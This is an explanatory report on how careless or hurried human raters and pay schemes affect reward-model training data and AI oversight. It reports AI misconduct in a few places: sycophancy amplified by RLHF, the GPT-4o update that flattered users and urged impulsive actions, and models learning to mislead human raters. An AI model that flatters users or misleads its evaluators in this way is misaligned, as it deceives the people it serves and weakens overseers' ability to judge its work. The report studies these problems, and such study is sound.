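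Krishna and colleagues told workers to expect mistakes, knew what kind of mistakes speed would cause and designed the task so that a program could correct them. A platform that only sets a timer causes the mistakes but doesn't correct them. The method failed on one task that resembles safety checking, in which workers had to react to pictures without a dog. They caught only 31% of these pictures, which had to stay on screen five times as long before workers caught 90%. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the method performs poorly when the target is a rare anomaly.

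Both studies support buying many cheap labels when the errors are independent. Sheng and colleagues simulated their errors and expected real labellers' errors to be correlated.

### Experiments with swapped labels

Researchers test how much label error a reward model can tolerate by reversing some of the labels in an existing preference dataset and training on the result. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) did this with HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training pairs. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy on a separate test set by just 0.9 percentage points. A rater who clicked at random a fifth of the time would cause that many errors.

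Label errors had a larger effect on the gaps between scores. Wu halved the average gap by reversing 16% of the labels for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. Both models are tiny by current standards. The comparison suggests that errors affect larger models less, so careless labels may do less harm to the reward models that leading developers train, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

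Wu then used the smaller gaps to explain the effect on users. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each damaged reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the reward model with no reversed labels scored the choice. As the share of reversed labels rose, the chosen answers beat a random pick by less, and at 50% they were no better than one. Yet every reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. A developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady progress even with a reward model that had learned nothing useful.

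Wu added errors to a dataset that already contained many: Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its raters only 63% of the time. The model that acted as judge had also learned from this dataset. The experiment therefore shows the effect of extra carelessness better than the total effect of careless labels.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found that random errors did limited damage. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 80.4%. With entirely random labels, it fell to 53.2%. Accuracy on safety questions stayed at about 74% or higher unless all the labels were random, probably because the difference between the two answers is usually obvious in those questions. Accuracy might fall further on safety questions where the difference is less obvious.

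Additional wrong labels seem to do more damage when many labels are already wrong. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*) trained a chatbot that is now far out of date and measured how often its answers beat those of the same model before training. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time when 45% of the labels were wrong.

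This pattern makes sense if a large dataset contains more information than the model needs, so that the first errors remove only what it can spare. The effect of haste therefore also depends on a project's initial error rate. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences were wrong by the standard of better-informed judges. A project that starts at 19% can probably tolerate a little more carelessness, but one that starts at 37% is close to the point where each further error does more harm.

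Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left Wu's reward model largely intact, but reversing the 30% that were the closest calls nearly destroyed what it had learned. This was Wu's most surprising result, because a wrong label should matter less when the two answers are almost equally good. Wu attributes it to reward models learning disproportionately from close calls. If so, haste does more harm than the overall error rate suggests, because hurried raters are most likely to guess on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model a consistent wrong rule, whereas a rater who guesses still gets about half of them right.

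### Errors that nobody notices

A loss of 0.9 points is unlikely to alarm anyone. According to Wu, statistical tests can detect reversed labels even when only 10% are reversed, but the tests require a clean dataset for comparison or several trained models, and developers seldom have the dataset or train the models. Wu gives the example of UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. People found a scoring bug in it only by reading through the data months after its release, and correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

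Raters can't be relied on to catch mistakes in their own labels. Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the page that asked for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They objected to only 9% of these switches. One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

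Some participants may have noticed the switch and kept quiet, since 40% showed some sign of awareness, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards, but the label is wrong either way. Explanations for switched answers were as long as those for genuine ones and took as much time to write, so an employer who asks raters for written reasons can't assume that a rater who gives a sensible reason chose carefully.

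### When the errors lean the same way

Extra labels can fix random errors like the ones in these experiments. But hurried raters may all fall back on the same quick cue, such as length, tidiness, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Their mistakes are then biased in the same direction, as they can be when raters copy each other or work under the same stress.

The formula needs only a small change. If *s* is the chance that the shortcut picks answer A, then

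$$\tilde{p} = hp + (1-h)s$$

Suppose that A is the better but shorter answer, and that careless raters always choose the longer one, so *s* is zero. If *h* = 0.7 and 60% of careful raters prefer A, only 42% of the labels favour it. More than 71% of careful raters would have to prefer A for it to get most of the labels.

The next table shows the chance that a majority of raters picks the better answer in this example, depending on what they do when they are careless.

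| Labels for the pair | Careless raters click at random | Careless raters pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 42% |
| 25 | 76% | 21% |
| 101 | 92% | 5% |

More labels bring the employer closer to the truth when careless raters click at random, but make the wrong answer look more certain when raters share a shortcut. In the second case, fifteen quick labels an hour would be worse than six careful ones, however little the quick ones cost.

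Methods that correct for random errors can also fail when the errors favour a feature such as length. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to length, so that shorter answers tended to win, and trained a chatbot with 2.8 billion parameters. When at least 20% of the labels were affected, a method designed to handle label errors did worse than training with no correction. The paper's own method performed better. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the type of error made little difference, because none of their three types favoured a particular feature.

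Random errors may even strengthen a model's reliance on a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 in Wu's reward model trained on the original labels. It rose to 0.29 after Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random, although the reversals added no preference for long answers. A plausible reason is that length is a simple pattern, which a model can still learn from labels too noisy for it to learn subtler ones.

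There is direct evidence that raters share a bias towards answers that agree with the user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an earlier analysis of human preference data in which raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's views. A chatbot that learns to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, explains mathematically how training can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Training makes the chatbot agree more often if, among the answers it would already give, those that agree with the user score higher on average than those that don't.

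A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers agree with the user, and that the agreeing and disagreeing answers are equally good, but raters choose the agreeing one with probability *a*. If training runs to its theoretical end point, with a weight of *β* on the penalty for changing, the odds of an agreeing answer become

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

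If raters prefer agreement by only 55 to 45, a chatbot trained with *β* = 0.5, the penalty weight Gao and colleagues used, would agree 60% of the time. With *β* = 0.1, it would agree 88% of the time. A developer might lower the penalty to make up for the gaps that random clicking has shrunk, but this can amplify the raters' careless preference for agreement.

None of these studies varied how much time raters had or how they were paid. Hurried raters probably rely more on quick cues, but we can only guess how much more. Careful raters may also prefer answers that agree with them.

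### Lenient verdicts from inconsistent raters

In oversight data, errors towards leniency are the most worrying. Ghafouri and colleagues found a possible case in PluriHarms, a dataset in which about 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. They compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average than the other half. That gap helps explain why removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

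Some of the inconsistency in such data is hard to defend. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to much the same request in different words. In another dataset, PRISM, where people scored the quality of a chatbot's replies, one rater gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

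It is less clear that the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were wrong about harm. The measure counts different scores for prompts on the same theme as inconsistency, but those prompts can differ a great deal. A rater could sensibly give a low score to a question about how schools store grades and a high score to a request for pupils' personal details. Some of the raters the measure flags may therefore be the most discerning. Raters who score at random could also look lenient without favouring low scores, because random scores average about 50 and would pull the average down wherever careful raters tend to score above 50.

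Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five raters, a realistic number for AI feedback. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. Verdicts changed with both halves, which suggests that some prompts are so borderline that almost any change of panel will change the verdict. A developer who relies on five raters would get different safety labels depending on which raters were working.

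Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so they would be little help in screening out bad raters in advance, which is the usual remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues prefer the explanation that people often have no settled opinion to report, but they acknowledge that inattention is a simpler one. They reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. This rules out the most blatant careless clicking, but someone can pass an occasional check and still skim the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether removing or down-weighting such raters produces a better reward model.

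### Users' votes as the reward

Developers also get free labels from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in many chatbots. The users who click them are neither paid per label nor timed, but they also have no duty to check the answers. A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone at that moment, and the user may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which the company recognised as a safety concern.

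OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second, more specific explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it said that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". The votes may therefore have done harm partly by displacing other judgements that had restrained the model.

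More votes would not have helped, because tendencies that voters share, including a liking for praise, do not average out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and if even a tiny fraction of them vote, random errors almost vanish from the average.

This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes in the update. OpenAI also defended the votes as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. That is reasonable for complaints, which often point to a definite fault, but approval may mean only that the answer was pleasant to read. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

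Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by visitors' votes have the same weakness in principle. Visitors can vote for the answer that reads better without checking either one, which gives developers who want a high ranking a reason to train for whatever wins votes.

Before the release, OpenAI had conflicting evidence about the GPT-4o update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of the company's testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", though nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Ordinary users liked the update in trials that compared it with the old version. The company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

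## How can accuracy be paid for when there is no answer key?

To pay for accuracy, an employer has to measure it, but most preference labels have no known right answer to check against. Employers can pay raters for agreeing with one another, but this can reward herding and shared shortcuts. They can also mix in questions with known answers (gold questions), ask an expert to check a sample of the work, or have raters label some items twice without telling them which.

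### How many gold questions are enough?

Six yes-or-no gold questions catch guessers better than two, because someone who flips a coin gets two right 25% of the time but six right only 1.6% of the time. However, a rater who is 95% accurate gets all six right only about 74% of the time, so an employer who requires a perfect score would turn away about one in four of these good raters.

The table gives each rater's chance of passing under different rules. The rater in the middle column guesses on 30% of items and gets the rest right, which comes to 85% accuracy.

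| Pass mark | Flips a coin | Guesses on 30% of items | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 25% | 72% | 90% |
| 6 out of 6 | 1.6% | 38% | 74% |
| 5 out of 6 | 11% | 78% | 97% |
| 17 out of 20 | 0.1% | 65% | 98% |
| 45 out of 50 | Almost never | 22% | 96% |

A short test catches people who never read the items. Catching most of those who skim, without losing good raters, takes about 50 questions.

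In safety checks, the mix of gold questions matters as much as the number. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and the employer draws six gold questions at random, there is a 74% chance that none of them includes an unsafe answer. A rater who marks everything "safe" would therefore pass as often as one who is 95% accurate. To prevent this, the employer has to include more unsafe answers than raters would normally see, and an alert rater may notice.

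### Recognisable and disguised questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens of gold questions, up to about a hundred. They say each question's answer should be certain, because the employer learns nothing from a wrong answer if thoughtful people would split evenly. The questions should also look like the rest of the work, so that raters treat both alike.

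To find such questions cheaply, they select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then remove the bad ones. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's most confident 10% of choices matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time. But this method fills the test with easy questions, so passing it is weak evidence that a rater handles close calls well. The questions may also reflect the reward model's biases. If the model favours long answers, a rater could score fairly well by always choosing the longer one.

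The same team tested whether disguising gold questions helps. They asked 90 people on Prolific to judge which of two chatbot answers was safer. Each person saw nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base fee for getting both of those right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus. The table shows how accurate people were on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

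| Gold questions | People who got both right | People who got at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Recognisable | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that disguised questions are better at picking out good raters. That is plausible, but the two gaps differ by only four points. With 45 people in each group and seven pairs per person, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about five points.

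The instructions told people to choose a randomly selected response, and in one published example that response coached a user in shaming an ex online. Someone who conscientiously picked the safer answer would have failed that check. Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Showing raters their mistakes

Employers usually keep gold questions secret. With "visible gold", the software shows raters how they did and the right answer immediately after a gold question. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, tested this on Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around every face in photographs that each contained one to 14 faces. The score, out of 100, was the average overlap between the worker's boxes and the correct ones,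 counting a missed face as zero.

Workers averaged 73.7 without feedback and 75.5 with a visible gold question in every five photographs. Adding a bonus for high scores did no better than warning workers that they would lose future tasks if their scores were low.

An improved version raised the score to 79.3. It tested workers often at first and then less often, showed them their running score, and paid bonuses at set levels. Anyone who failed a gold question got another one next, and three failures in a row could get a worker blocked. The biggest gains came on the most crowded photographs, where tired or hurried workers have the most to skip.

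Some of the improvement probably came from which workers stayed, since many left after a few tasks once they encountered the checks. This matters even if an employer doesn't mind how the quality rose, because training people and driving some away have different costs. The smaller differences are also less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests treated each annotation as independent evidence. Only 24 people did all the work in the group without feedback, and one or two busy workers could move an average by two points.

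Visible gold questions also become less useful over time, because workers who have seen the answers can recognise the questions and warn others. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that browser plug-ins make this easier. Employers therefore need a steady supply of new gold questions, which may not exist for subjective work.

### Expert review where people disagree

When there is no certain answer, the usual fallback is to have a senior rater or specialist judge a sample of the items and check how often the original rater agrees with that judgment. Liu and colleagues explain why this is a weak check on preferences in the revised version of *How Humans Help LLMs*.

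They again assume that a rater judges a share *h* of pairs with care and tosses a coin for the rest. If a careful rater prefers answer A with probability *p*, and the expert does so with probability *p*<sub>e</sub>, the two agree with probability

$$\frac{1 + \bar{c}\,h}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where *c̄* is the average of *c* over all the pairs. If 95% of people, experts included, prefer the same condolence letter, *c* is 0.81 and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time. If people split 70 to 30, *c* is only 0.16 and a fully careful rater agrees 58% of the time, barely more often than a coin would.

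Liu and colleagues estimated how many items per rater an expert would have to check to tell careful raters from careless ones in four real preference datasets. In three of them, doing this with tolerable reliability took roughly 100 to 500 items. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the employer knows exactly how people in general would split on every pair. If each rater labels 1,000 items a week and the employer assesses everyone weekly, experts would have to redo a few hundred of each rater's items. Liu and colleagues remark that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts. In the fourth dataset, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer checks were enough.

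### Asking the same question twice

Liu and colleagues propose using raters as their own experts. The software slips some pairs into the queue a second time and records how often the rater gives the same answer. If a careful rater contradicts themselves with probability *δ*/2, the two labels match with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,h}{2}$$

The preferences of other people no longer appear in the formula, so raters with unusual tastes lose nothing by being honest. Nobody has to pay an expert either, only the rater, for the repeated items. (The formula treats a rater as careful on both occasions or on neither. If care came and went between them, carelessness would lower the match rate further and be easier to spot.)

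The table shows how many checks an employer needs to tell a fully careful rater from one who guesses on 30% of items, with a 10% chance of error either way. This assumes that the employer looks only at the share of matches and that the expert's preferences are typical.

| Check | Careful rater matches | Rater who guesses on 30% matches | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, people split 95 to 5 | 90.5% | 78.4% | 55 |
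| Expert review, people split 70 to 30 | 58.0% | 55.6% | 2,800 |
| Repeated items, careful raters match themselves 95% of the time | 95.0% | 81.5% | 33 |
| Repeated items, careful raters match themselves 68% of the time | 68.0% | 62.6% | 510 |

The last row uses the 68% from the small experiment on memory-aware reward models, in which people judged the same answers twice. Liu and colleagues expect *δ* to be small, and in their main simulations a careful rater contradicts themselves on 1% of pairs. If 68% is closer to the truth, the employer needs about 500 repeats per rater, which is hardly cheaper than the expert. Repeats would still beat expert review on pairs where people split more evenly than 80 to 20. But people in that experiment contradicted themselves more often when they thought the two answers were close, so *δ* is probably higher on these pairs.

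A more serious weakness is that raters can be consistent without being accurate. A rater who always picks the longer answer matches their own earlier label every time, and so outscores a careful rater who occasionally changes their mind. So does a rater who always picks the left-hand answer, unless the software swaps the answers' positions the second time. Raters who remember what they chose, or who ask a chatbot that gives the same verdict twice, also look perfectly reliable. The model doesn't account for any of these raters, because it assumes that careless raters choose at random.

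Gold questions can catch some of what repeated items miss. An employer who suspects that raters favour length can include pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly right, such as a one-line reply with the correct painkiller dose beside three confident paragraphs with the wrong one. A rater who just picks the longer answer would fail nearly all of them. But neither gold questions nor repeated items do much to catch a rater who relies on a good chatbot.

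### A bonus for passing or pay for every point

An employer that has a measure of accuracy can tie pay to it in two simple ways. An all-or-nothing bonus pays a fixed sum to anyone who reaches a pass mark. Proportional pay rises by the same amount for each check passed, much as the fine in the Shenzhen typing experiment rose with each error.

In a hypothetical example, an employer shows each rater 50 pairs of responses a second time, and fully careful raters make the same choice both times for 95% of pairs. One scheme pays $10 for at least 45 matching choices. The other pays 20 cents for each match and deducts 20 cents for each mismatch.

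| Share of items judged with care | Average all-or-nothing bonus | Average proportional bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.62 | $9.00 |
| 90% | $6.62 | $8.10 |
| 80% | $2.81 | $7.20 |
| 50% | $0.02 | $4.50 |
| 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The all-or-nothing bonus gives raters a strong incentive to improve when they are close to the threshold and almost none when they are far below it. Someone who rates half the items carefully would gain only about 15 cents by increasing that share to 60%. Under proportional pay, every rater gains 90 cents for each additional 10% of the items they rate carefully.

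Liu and colleagues compare both schemes with an ideal contract, the one an employer could write if it could see a rater's care directly. The employer's loss relative to that ideal comes mainly from luck, for which raters who dislike risk want compensation, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. More checks reduce the luck, but at different speeds. With *n* checked items, the loss shrinks as

$$\text{all-or-nothing: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}}\right), \qquad \text{proportional: } \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n}\right)$$

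Θ means "within a constant factor of" when *n* is large. The Fisher information, 𝓘, measures how much one check reveals about the rater's care. It equals *c*²/(1 − *c*²*h*²), where *c* is *c̄* for expert review and 1 − *δ* for repeated items. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss by three quarters under proportional pay and by a little over half under an all-or-nothing bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay does.

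An all-or-nothing bonus does worse because raters adjust their effort to the test. With more checks, the result depends less on luck, so a rater who was comfortably above the mark can ease off and still expect to pass. Raters therefore settle closer to the mark, where they can still lose the bonus through an unlucky run. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders responded to a fixed mark in a similar way, doing less when they knew that finding five mistakes was enough. Earlier theorists had found that all-or-nothing bonuses were best, with a loss that shrinks exponentially as checks are added, but they assumed that workers choose between a few distinct levels of effort. Raters can ease off by any amount, so the newer assumption that effort varies continuously seems more realistic.

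The result says nothing about which scheme is better with 20 or 50 checks, because the constants hidden by Θ could favour either. It also rests on a long list of assumptions:

- Raters dislike risk, and each further bit of care costs them more effort than the last.
- They take the same care over every item, and the number of items is fixed, so they can't earn more by rushing.
- Careless labels are coin tosses.
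- The employer knows enough about raters' tastes and costs to predict how they will respond to a contract.

The second assumption rules out the temptation that a piece rate creates. An employer who pays by the item would have to make the quality bonus large enough to also outweigh the fee for the next item.

If raters don't mind risk, proportional pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks, even one. The reward per match must then be proportional to 1/*c*, so it rises as the check gets noisier. Raters would need to earn 5.6 times as much per match under expert review of pairs that split 70 to 30 as on repeated items with a *c* of 0.9, and few would be indifferent to swings in pay that large.

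The proofs come with simulations but no experiment on raters. The Prolific experiment offered everyone an all-or-nothing bonus, so it can't settle the comparison.

### Double or nothing

Under both schemes, raters have to answer every question, even when they have no idea. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, add an "I'm not sure" button and look for a way of paying that gets people to use it honestly. The employer first chooses a threshold *T*, the confidence above which it wants an answer. If a task contains *G* gold questions and the worker gets *C* of them right, the pay is

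$$\mu\,T^{\,G-C} \text{ if no gold answer is wrong, and otherwise } 0$$

where *μ* is the most a worker can earn. With three gold questions, a threshold of one half and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct gold answer. One wrong gold answer reduces it to nothing, while "I'm not sure" leaves it unchanged.

This encourages honesty. Suppose a worker has probability *q* of being right about a gold question. Answering multiplies the pay by 1/*T* if the answer is right and by zero if it is wrong, so on average by *q*/*T*. Skipping leaves the pay unchanged, so answering is worthwhile exactly when *q* is greater than *T*. Workers don't know which questions are gold, so the same reasoning applies to every question.

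Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that encourages honest skipping and pays nothing to a worker whose gold answers are all wrong. It also pays random clickers little. With three yes-or-no gold questions, someone who guesses every answer earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds up the rewards. But the employer must pay something to people who skip everything, because Shah and Zhou show that paying them nothing would push workers who know none of the answers to guess.

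Good workers bear a lot of risk under this rule. Someone who is 95% accurate on every question loses everything 14% of the time with three gold questions and 40% of the time with ten. An employer who follows the advice to use dozens of gold questions would have to spread them over many small batches and pay for each batch separately.

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, from recognising the Golden Gate Bridge to transcribing speech. In each task, 35 people worked under "double or nothing", 35 under a version with several levels of confidence, and 35 under ordinary pay for each correct answer with no option to skip. People who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, and paying them usually cost the same or less. According to the slides for *Double or Nothing*, errors fell by 75% for the bridge, 60% for dog breeds and 50% for transcribing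 text, and workers chose "I don't know" for 20% to 25% of items.

Part of this gain is automatic, since skipping the questions people are unsure of raises the accuracy of the remaining answers. Shah and Zhou therefore also compared majority votes of three to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the votes were more accurate with skipping, often with half the errors or fewer. But the experiment changed both the buttons and the pay, so an "I'm not sure" button with ordinary pay might have produced much of the gain. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary. They doubt that people fully understand the pay rule after working under it for a few minutes for small sums, and they expect its protection against gaming to matter mainly over the long run.

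The rule requires questions with one correct answer, so it can be used for checking drug doses but not for rating condolence letters. In fact-checking, the skips are also useful because the employer can use them to decide which items to send to a specialist.

### What checks cost the raters

Any check on raters' work will sometimes be wrong, and the pay scheme determines who loses money when it is. Suppose a platform rejects any batch in which the rater misses a gold question, and pays nothing for that batch. With six gold questions per batch, a rater who is 95% accurate on a job advertised at $15 an hour would lose about one batch in four and average $11 an hour.

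The risk of unfair rejection can put workers off before they start. In Huang and colleagues' survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 22% said an employer had unfairly rejected their work for finishing too quickly. About 40% said an employer's record of approving work affects how much effort they put in, and 36% said it affects whether they start at all. A strict employer could therefore lose careful people who can find work elsewhere. Huang and colleagues recommend giving a reason with each rejection. They also suggest short, paid qualifying tasks before the main job, so that an employer can turn people away without refusing to pay for hours of finished work.

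Paying a bonus afterwards avoids rejecting work, but workers have to trust that the money will come. Hettiachchi and colleagues offered one group a listed fee of only a few cents a photograph and promised to raise the total later to 4 cents for every correctly marked face. This was close to the proportional pay favoured in theory, and other workers earned about the same amount per face without the condition. Yet the group promised the bonus scored 59.5, against 73.7 for workers on an ordinary fixed price.

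Hettiachchi and colleagues think that workers were unwilling to do extra work without a guarantee, even though the requester's account had a 99% approval rate. That agrees with what workers told Huang and colleagues about bonuses from strangers. But workers in the bonus group spent longer on each photograph (243 seconds compared with 183), which doesn't fit well with that explanation. The low listed price may also have attracted less skilled workers. Whatever the reason, an accuracy bonus seems safer when it is added to a decent guaranteed wage than when it replaces one.

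Expert review also penalizes honest raters whose preferences are in the minority. Suppose an expert prefers the more formal of two condolence letters 70% of the time, and raters from a different background prefer it only 30% of the time. Then *c* is −0.16. A careful rater from that background agrees with the expert on 42% of pairs, while one who clicks at random agrees on 50%. If pay rises with agreement, these raters earn less by reading the letters than by clicking at random. They would earn the most by guessing the expert's choice, just as raters paid to agree with each other would guess the majority's.

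Gold questions also penalise unusual preferences if they include matters of taste, so they are fairest when limited to facts and clear breaches of the guidelines. Repeated items penalise only unstable preferences, not unusual ones. They can still be unfair to a rater who learns something between the two labels, for example by looking up a drug dose, and corrects the earlier answer.

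## Does paying for accuracy help when people check work they could not do themselves?

An accuracy bonus pays people to try harder, which helps only if trying harder brings them closer to the right answer. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, offering workers an extra dollar didn't improve their transcripts of accented speech, probably because listening again seldom made the words clearer. Extra effort can also fail to help people check an AI's answer. Most raters can look up the maximum dose of a painkiller in a minute or two. But if a chatbot compares two chemotherapy regimens for a patient with kidney disease, the same raters could read for an hour and still have to guess, while an oncologist might settle the question quickly. Whether extra effort improves accuracy therefore depends on the rater as well as the task.

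### When agreeing with the AI pays best

Raters who can't judge an answer can still accept it because the AI is usually right. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right. If a checker rejects wrong answers with probability *d* and right answers with probability *f*, the checker's verdicts are right with probability

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,d$$

Someone who accepts everything is right with probability *a*, so checking improves on this only if

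$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To give more correct verdicts than they would by approving everything, checkers must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one if the AI is right 75% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely if it is right 95% of the time. So as AI improves, a bonus for correct verdicts increasingly rewards agreeing with the AI over checking its answers. An employer who mainly wants to find faults, as with rare unsafe answers, would have to pay more for catching a fault than for approving a good answer.

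In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people on Prolific each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 (a model now long out of date), and then answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. The model's direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

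People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's direct answers. Of the 192 people, 72 (37.5%) correctly answered the question that the model had got wrong. The overall score implies that people went wrong on about 18% of the questions the model had got right. The first rate is about twice the second, but it needed to be three times as high to match the model's score, because the model got three questions right for every one it got wrong. The 72 successes also overstate people's ability to catch mistakes, because in 20 of them the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. People found contradictions or pieced together the answer by probing in only 40.

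Half the participants knew about a £6 bonus, on top of about £18 for the session, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. The bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated their way of questioning scored at least ten percentage points higher on similar questions, which nobody achieved. Because it didn't depend on participants' own verdicts, the result is weak evidence about paying people for accuracy.

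### Twenty minutes of research per answer

The second experiment is closer to well-paid rating work. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 answers on similar subjects from GPT-4, which is also now outdated. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes searching the web before giving a verdict on each answer. Half of them also received an AI-written list of things to look up. Everyone earned $17.50 for each completed question, or about $50 an hour, and people in the second wave of recruits earned another $15 for each correct verdict.

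| | First wave, no accuracy bonus (67 people) | Second wave, $15 per correct verdict (39 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer | 74% right | 74% right |
| Saw the AI's answer and the research list | 72% right | 75% right |
| Would have scored by accepting every answer | 75% | 75% |

The bonus nearly doubled the pay for a correct verdict, yet no group did better than someone would by accepting everything. The researchers didn't assign people to the waves at random and also changed the instructions, so this isn't a clean test of the bonus. For example, they explicitly allowed the second wave to research for longer than 20 minutes, though few people did.

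The bonus also gave people little reason to do better than the AI. Someone who accepted every answer would have earned an average bonus of $11.25 a question, compared with $13.50 for someone who was right 90% of the time. People had to record their screens, which kept them from skipping the research, but they could still put little effort into it.

Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in the wave with the bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect that finding support for any of an answer's claims made people more inclined to believe its conclusion. If so, a bonus that leads raters to do more research could make some of them more confident in a wrong answer.

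Ten other people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, with scores from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the answers. The group was small, so this result may be partly luck, but it suggests that some non-experts can do this work well and that an employer might gain more by finding them than by offering everyone a bonus.

### Three minutes per answer

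Raters who could find the right answer may not have enough time to do so. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether an AI's program was correct. Depending on the model, people misjudged 41% to 59% of the reading answers and 31% to 46% of the programs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

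Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, but the incentive to be careful was weaker than it looks. A verdict on a reading answer paid $3 if right and $1.50 if wrong. Someone who guessed immediately would average $2.25 per verdict, and raising accuracy from 50% to 60% would add only 15 cents. If another item was waiting, the scheme rewarded speed much as a piece rate does.

For the programs, a verdict given with complete confidence paid $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" paid $2. A student with no idea of the answer could therefore expect $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn that their scheme is not a proper scoring rule. Shah and Zhou's scheme creates the opposite incentive by rewarding raters for admitting when they don't know.

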